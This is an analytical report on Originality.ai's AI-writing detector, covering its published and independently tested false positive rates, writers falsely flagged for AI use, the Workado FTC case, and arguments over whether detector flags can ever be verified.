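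Originality.ai regards a high score after such editing more as a correct detection of AI influence than as a false positive. The University of Notre Dame (2024) takes the same view in its policy on editing tools and warns students that a few suggestions can produce a 100% flag. This view is defensible if everyone has agreed to a ban on AI editing. But ContentWriters explicitly allowed Grammarly while scanning work with Originality.ai, so a writer could follow its rules and still get a score that looked like evidence of breaking them.

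### Gillham on Google and writers' pay

Gillham told Germain that the company heard stories of people harmed by its product "more than we wish we did", and on 8th Layer Insights he said that a false positive adds to the pain AI is already causing writers. He defended detectors by saying that publishers needed them to avoid trouble with Google and writers needed them to protect their pay.

Gillham told Germain that Google was "aggressively going after AI spam". He had heard from companies whose entire sites had disappeared from Google's search results, and they said they hadn't known their writers were using AI. Originality.ai's homepage also listed protection from Google as its first benefit. A Google spokesperson told Germain that this misinterpreted its policy. Google objects to low-value content produced at scale to manipulate rankings, "however it is produced", and does not penalize a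 site just for containing some AI text.

On the podcast, Gillham claimed more cautiously that publishing AI content raises the risk of becoming "collateral damage" in Google's fight against spam. This is possible, since Google's automated systems can also make mistakes, but the stories of vanished sites do not establish it. A site full of mass-produced articles could have disappeared because the articles were worthless. A client gains no protection by dismissing a writer who did not use AI. Still, Berben's client was terrified of a Google penalty, according to Authory, and WriterAccess warned in its FAQ that AI-generated content risked one.

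Gillham argued that without detectors, more people could compete for writing jobs by pasting in text from ChatGPT, and rates would fall. This is plausible, because a client who can't tell human writing from AI text has little reason to pay more for human writing. Gillham had seen the price difference first-hand, having run a service that openly sold AI-assisted articles for much less than human ones. But he offered no figures on pay, and detectors don't stop clients from openly choosing AI, as some of Gasuras's had done before her first warning. Every copywriter Germain interviewed considered detectors the problem, but he was reporting on false accusations, so he was unlikely to meet writers who had kept a client because a detector had caught a competitor.

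On a later podcast, The Copywriter Club's *Copy, Originality and A.I. with Jon Gillham*, Gillham advised writers to draft in Google Docs and use the company's free browser extension, which replays how a document was written. He described a writer for Originality.ai who denied using AI, then admitted it after the company replayed the document. Checking how a document was written is better than acting on a score alone, but Mark and Berben had offered their clients much the same evidence, and the clients preferred the score.

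### Academic use and the argument from volume

Gillham told Germain that the company advised against using the detector in academia and "strongly" against using it for disciplinary action. But Germain found a company blog post that called AI detection "essential" in the classroom. *AI in the Classroom*, a later article by English on the company's site, recommends detectors to teachers while stressing that a score is a probability and not proof of guilt. On The Copywriter Club's podcast, Gillham put the false positive rate at 1% to 3% and said that academic discipline would require a rate of zero.

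He thought professional writers were safer because they produce more work, which gives the algorithm more chances to get it right, while students hand in only a few essays a year. But more work also means more chances of a false flag, so a freelancer with 50 articles is more likely to get at least one than a student with five essays. The extra work helps only if the client judges all the results together. The table compares a client who acts on any flag with one who waits for at least five flags in 50 articles, again treating errors as independent. The second row is for a hypothetical writer whose style triggers the detector 20% of the time.

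| Writer's false positive rate | At least 1 flag in 5 texts | At least 1 flag in 50 texts | At least 5 flags in 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 13% | 76% | about 1% |
| 20% | 67% | nearly 100% | 98% |

If the client is patient, Gillham's argument works well for the average writer, whose risk of a false accusation falls from 76% to about 1%. Patience hardly helps the second writer, whose long run of flags looks like overwhelming evidence. Gillham acknowledged on The Copywriter Club's podcast that some writers have a style close to the default style of AI models and get false positives "at a higher rate". He also told 8th Layer Insights that the detector did "terrible" on legal texts and patents, so a freelancer who specializes in legal content might be flagged repeatedly.

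Berben's client checked a run of his articles and treated the high scores as further evidence against him, though many of those articles dated from before ChatGPT was widely available. The dates don't fully prove his innocence, because writing tools based on GPT-3 already existed. But unless the client had some reason to suspect that Berben had used them, the old scores mainly showed how the detector scored his style, and they should have made the new 95% score much less convincing.

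## What Originality.ai has claimed and advised since 2025, and what outside tests found

In July 2024, a month after Germain's article appeared, Originality.ai began selling Lite alongside Turbo. From then on, a writer's risk of being falsely flagged depended partly on which model the client chose.

### Published false positive rates

The company's guide *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* includes a release history with these rates:

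| Model | Released | Published false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo 3.0 | February 2024 | 2.8% |
| Lite 1.0.0 | July 2024 | under 1% |
| Turbo 3.0.1 | October 2024 | under 3% |
| Multilingual 2.0.0 | May 2025 | 2.4% |
| Lite 1.0.1 | June 2025 | 0.5% |
| Turbo 3.0.2 | September 2025 | 1.5% |
| Academic 0.0.5 | September 2025 | under 1% |
| AI Allowance 4.0 | July 2026 | "low", no figure |
| 5.0 and 5.0 Max | October 2026 | no single figure |

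Turbo's published false positive rate nearly halved between February 2024 and September 2025 but was still three times Lite's. Clients who chose Turbo to enforce a ban on AI therefore accepted about three times as many false flags. The release history does not describe the human texts used to measure these rates, and different test sets may account for part of the gap.

AI Allowance let users accept up to 0%, 5%, 15%, 25% or 40% AI in a text, so an agency that permitted Grammarly no longer had to treat every trace of it as a violation. The company tested the model on 300 student essays for Gillham's *Turnitin Review* (2026). At the 40% setting, the model flagged none of the 100 human essays, 11 of the 100 human essays that AI had polished, and all 100 AI-generated essays. The company withdrew AI Allowance after about three months, when it released version 5.0 in October 2026.

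### Version 5.0 on human writing

The company advertises 5.0 and the more expensive 5.0 Max as more than 99% accurate. Gillham's *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* (2026) gives results on six public collections of human writing, which are more useful than a single rate would be. He reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Human-written texts | Number | Flagged by 5.0 | Flagged by 5.0 Max |
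|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE 2.0 (American school essays) | 25,996 | 12 | 11 |
| ELLIPSE (essays by English learners) | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PELIC (writing by English learners) | 5,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's passages by established authors | 495 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts from a University of Chicago study | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| TOEFL essays from the Stanford study | 91 | 1 | 0 |

Altogether, 5.0 flagged 16 of 36,982 texts, or about 0.04%. The TOEFL row gives the figure missing from the company's 2023 reply, and flags on those essays fell from 69 to one. Training on the essays could explain this result, as it could GPTZero's perfect score on them, but 5.0 also flagged only three of the 10,000 other texts by English learners.

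The 0.04% rate may not apply to freelancers, though, because nearly 98% of these texts are by students or language learners. The detector flagged none of the other 895, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Gillham also doesn't explain how he counted human texts that the detector labelled "Mixed", and a writer could lose the job over that label if the client allows no AI.

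Results are weaker outside English. The company tested 5.0 on 15,000 human and 15,000 AI texts in 30 languages, using examples it calls adversarial, and reports an F1 score of 92.01%. F1 combines the share of AI texts detected with the share of flagged texts that are in fact AI. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, that score implies an accuracy between 91% and 93%. The announcement doesn't include a false positive rate for this test.

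The company recommends 5.0 Max for high-stakes decisions, at $1 per 1,000 words instead of 10 cents. Using Max on the six collections of human writing would have prevented two of the 16 false flags. Max does better on texts that people and AI wrote together, correctly classifying 901 of 1,000 as mixed, compared with 829 for 5.0.

### The new meaning of the score

As late as March 2026, the company's help page *AI Score* (2026) defined the score as the likelihood that AI had generated a text. In July, another help page, *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI* (2026), listed "Interpreting the score as the percentage written by AI" among common mistakes. Three months later, with version 5.0, the company made that interpretation the official definition. The software now labels a text "Likely Original" if it estimates that less than 10% is AI-written, "Mixed Writing" from 10% to 80%, and "Likely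 AI" above that.

Old and new scores are therefore not comparable. Germain's own article scored 30% AI in 2024, which correctly classed it as human-written, but the same score from version 5.0 would mean that AI had produced nearly a third of it. A contract that allows "up to 20% AI" used to require a fairly confident verdict of human authorship, but now appears to let the writer generate a fifth of the text with AI. To find out whether a writer's habits have changed, a client would have to rescan the old articles with the new model.

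The new definition is closer to what clients already thought the score meant. But without a margin of error, a percentage of AI text doesn't show the software's level of confidence, which the old score was meant to measure.

### Tests by outside researchers

The University of Chicago comparison is the most detailed outside test. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models each wrote a matching set. The researchers ran all the texts through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai's Turbo and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model. The table shows the results with 0.5 out of 1 as the threshold for flagging a text as AI.

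| Detector | False positive rate | AI texts missed, depending on the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai Turbo | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Turbo wrongly flagged about one human text in 900, far fewer than the company's own figures suggest. It was much worse at detecting AI text, missing 37.3% of the texts by Claude Opus 4 and 16.1% by GPT-4.1. Both results are largely due to a cautious cut-off. When Jabarian and Imas loosened it until Turbo flagged about 5% of human texts, Turbo missed under 1% of Claude Opus 4's. Pangram had little trade-off between the two kinds of error, missing at most 0.35% of any model's texts with false positives capped at 0.5%. Turbo missed up to 23% under the same cap.

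Text length also affected the false positive rate. With cut-offs tuned separately for each kind of text, Turbo flagged no human-written blog posts and 0.3% of news articles, but 1.7% of Amazon reviews and 2.2% of restaurant reviews. The Amazon reviews averaged 80 words, about as long as many product descriptions.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the versions of AI detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2 flagged 19, or 3.8%, more than twice the 1.5% Originality.ai had published for that model. But 16 of the 19 were fiction. Turbo flagged only two of the 165 blog passages (1.2%) and one of the 165 scientific passages, so Originality.ai's figure was reasonably accurate for the kind of work most freelancers sell. Each author contributed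 five passages, and a few authors whose styles tend to trigger the detector may account for many of the flags.

The fiction result is hard to reconcile with the Chicago study, in which Turbo flagged only 0.25% of novel excerpts even with a very low cut-off. The Chicago excerpts came from novels published before 2000, while Epoch AI used published short fiction, and the Turbo versions probably differed. A short-story writer could have faced a false-positive risk many times higher than the company's rate or the Chicago average.

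Turbo also missed AI text more often when the text imitated a particular author. It missed one of 297 passages written from a plain prompt, but 53 of 297 (18%) when the AI model had five of the author's passages to imitate. Pangram missed 30 of these imitations and GPTZero missed 32.

### The company's list of favourable studies

Neither test appears in the table of 18 third-party studies in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*, although the company uses texts from both to promote version 5.0. The table does include Pratama's paper, with scores the company got by running the texts itself.

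Other entries omit the less favorable part of a result. For the study by Hadra et al., the company lists a detection rate of 83% but not the detector's overall accuracy, which was 69%. Gillham reports the 69% figure in *Turnitin Review*, where it compares favorably with Turnitin's 61%.

Originality.ai lists its 96% accuracy in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), a test on Arabic articles, but not its 8% false positive rate. The company also praises the detector's "high sensitivity to AI-polished text". The paper treats that sensitivity as a fault. Originality.ai flagged 88% of human-written articles after the AI models Mistral or Gemma-3 had lightly polished them. As in the Grammarly dispute, whether it was right to flag them depends on whether the client allowed AI polishing.

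### The Workado case

A vendor's accuracy claim can be badly wrong when customers scan a different kind of text from the one the vendor tested. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. According to the National Law Review, the FTC's complaint cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector with material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing.

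A flag from such a detector would be nearly worthless as evidence against a blogger, despite the 98% claim. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence". Goodman and Metrey (2025), in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*, date the order to August 2025 and note that Workado must also notify customers.

Originality.ai cites the Workado case as a reason for vendors to publish their test data. Its accuracy claims are much better supported than Workado's, since it has published sample sizes for version 5.0 and scored far above 53% in outside tests. Still, given the multilingual results, its "99%+" claim is open to the same question about which texts it applies to.

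### From web publishers to schools

In its reply to the Stanford study, Originality.ai said that its detector was not for academic use, and Gillham still advised against such use in 2024. In September 2025, the company released the Academic model, which it described as built for educators. It now offers a plugin for Moodle, which schools and universities use to run courses, and works with Google Classroom. The company retired the Academic model in September 2026, and schools have since been using the same general models as web publishers.

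The company still warns in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* that the false positive rate, even if low, is too high for disciplinary action. In *Turnitin Review*, Gillham advises schools to use a score to start a review but not to decide it. He also tells them to test a detector on recent work by their own students, show accused students the evidence and keep a record of flags that turn out to be wrong. This is good advice, but it is easy to ignore when a plugin puts a score beside every essay.

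The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, advises against using AI detectors in assessment. Webb-Davies writes in *The Question of AI Detection* that Oxford endorses no detector for academic decisions.

### Accusations since 2025

A search for accusations from 2025 and 2026 found none known to be based on an Originality.ai score. Such cases may well exist without being reported publicly, because freelancers who lose a client don't get a hearing that would create a public record, and some platforms make writers sign non-disclosure agreements.

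Accusations of AI use in general have continued. Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports that the mother of Ailsa Ostovitz, a student, met Ailsa's teachers that November about claims that Ailsa had used AI for schoolwork. In Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, a lecturer in the Maldives who regularly reports students for suspected cheating describes facing the same accusation over a research paper. The Authors Guild discusses a 2026 dispute over a story in the literary magazine Granta that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Granta and the Commonwealth Foundation, which present the prize involved, stood by the story.

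### Advice to clients and accused writers

The company's current advice to clients would have helped several of the writers Germain interviewed. In *AI Detector False Positives*, Gillham advises against a hard rule that every text must meet a certain score, and describes scores as a signal, not proof of misconduct. *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI* extends the warning beyond schools, saying that no detector should be the sole basis for an employment or publishing decision either. It tells clients to talk to the author and not to make people rewrite authentic work until it "passes". WriterAccess came close to requiring such rewrites when it sent high-scoring orders back for revision.

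Gillham advises accused writers to collect research notes, version history and similar earlier work, and to check whether their contract mentions AI or a particular score. He also advises students to read their school's policy and reply politely. Anyone in either group who wrote in Google Docs can replay their drafting with the company's browser extension.

This leaves accused writers to prove their innocence, partly with software from the company whose detector flagged their work. The extension may help some writers win disputes, and it helps those who install it before they are accused. But someone who drafted in Microsoft Word and pasted the result into Google Docs will have little to replay. The company tells clients that missing history proves nothing, though Mark had a timestamped draft in 2024 and still lost his client.

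Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that the burden of proof belongs to the institution and that revision history is no longer reliable evidence. AI agents can draft and revise a document gradually, leaving a history that looks human. If so, a replay of the revisions can't settle a dispute either way, although faking one takes more effort than pasting in a finished article.

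### The objection that nobody can verify a flag

Bassett and colleagues reject AI detectors in education because a teacher cannot verify a flag on real coursework, however low the published error rate. They argue that the usual follow-up checks don't solve this, because several detectors may share the same flaws, a suspicious teacher will find phrases that seem to confirm the suspicion, and a change in style may mean that the student has improved. In their view, no combination of such evidence can show that misconduct is more likely than not.

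In *AI Detector False Positives*, Gillham accepts that AI detection "does not provide a provable output for each piece of text", so he wants people to treat the score as a signal. He disagrees about the follow-up checks. The company recommends comparing earlier work and suggests that schools with Turnitin could use Originality.ai as an independent second signal. But all the detectors in the Stanford team's test wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, which is a good reason to doubt how independent a second detector is.

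The conclusion that such evidence can never be enough goes too far. Bassett and colleagues use the example of a detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate. With those rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong once more than about 1.1% of papers are AI-written. Nobody knows the exact share, as they rightly say, but a teacher can often be confident that it is above 1.1%.

Their argument is stronger on the 1% rate. It is an average, and such rates come mostly from tests on writing that predates ChatGPT, because researchers can be sure that people wrote it. But people who now read AI text every day may be starting to write like it. Webb-Davies describes an Oxford colleague, a non-native English speaker, who used ChatGPT to learn academic phrasing. An essay she wrote before using ChatGPT scored 0% on the detector Winston AI. As her English improved, the scores on essays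 she had written entirely herself rose until the detector flagged one as significantly AI-generated.

The Epoch AI, Chicago and TOEFL texts in version 5.0's results all predate ChatGPT, so they cannot be used to measure how often the detector flags people like her. The company suggests scanning a writer's older work, but that would not have cleared her, because her older work scored 0%.
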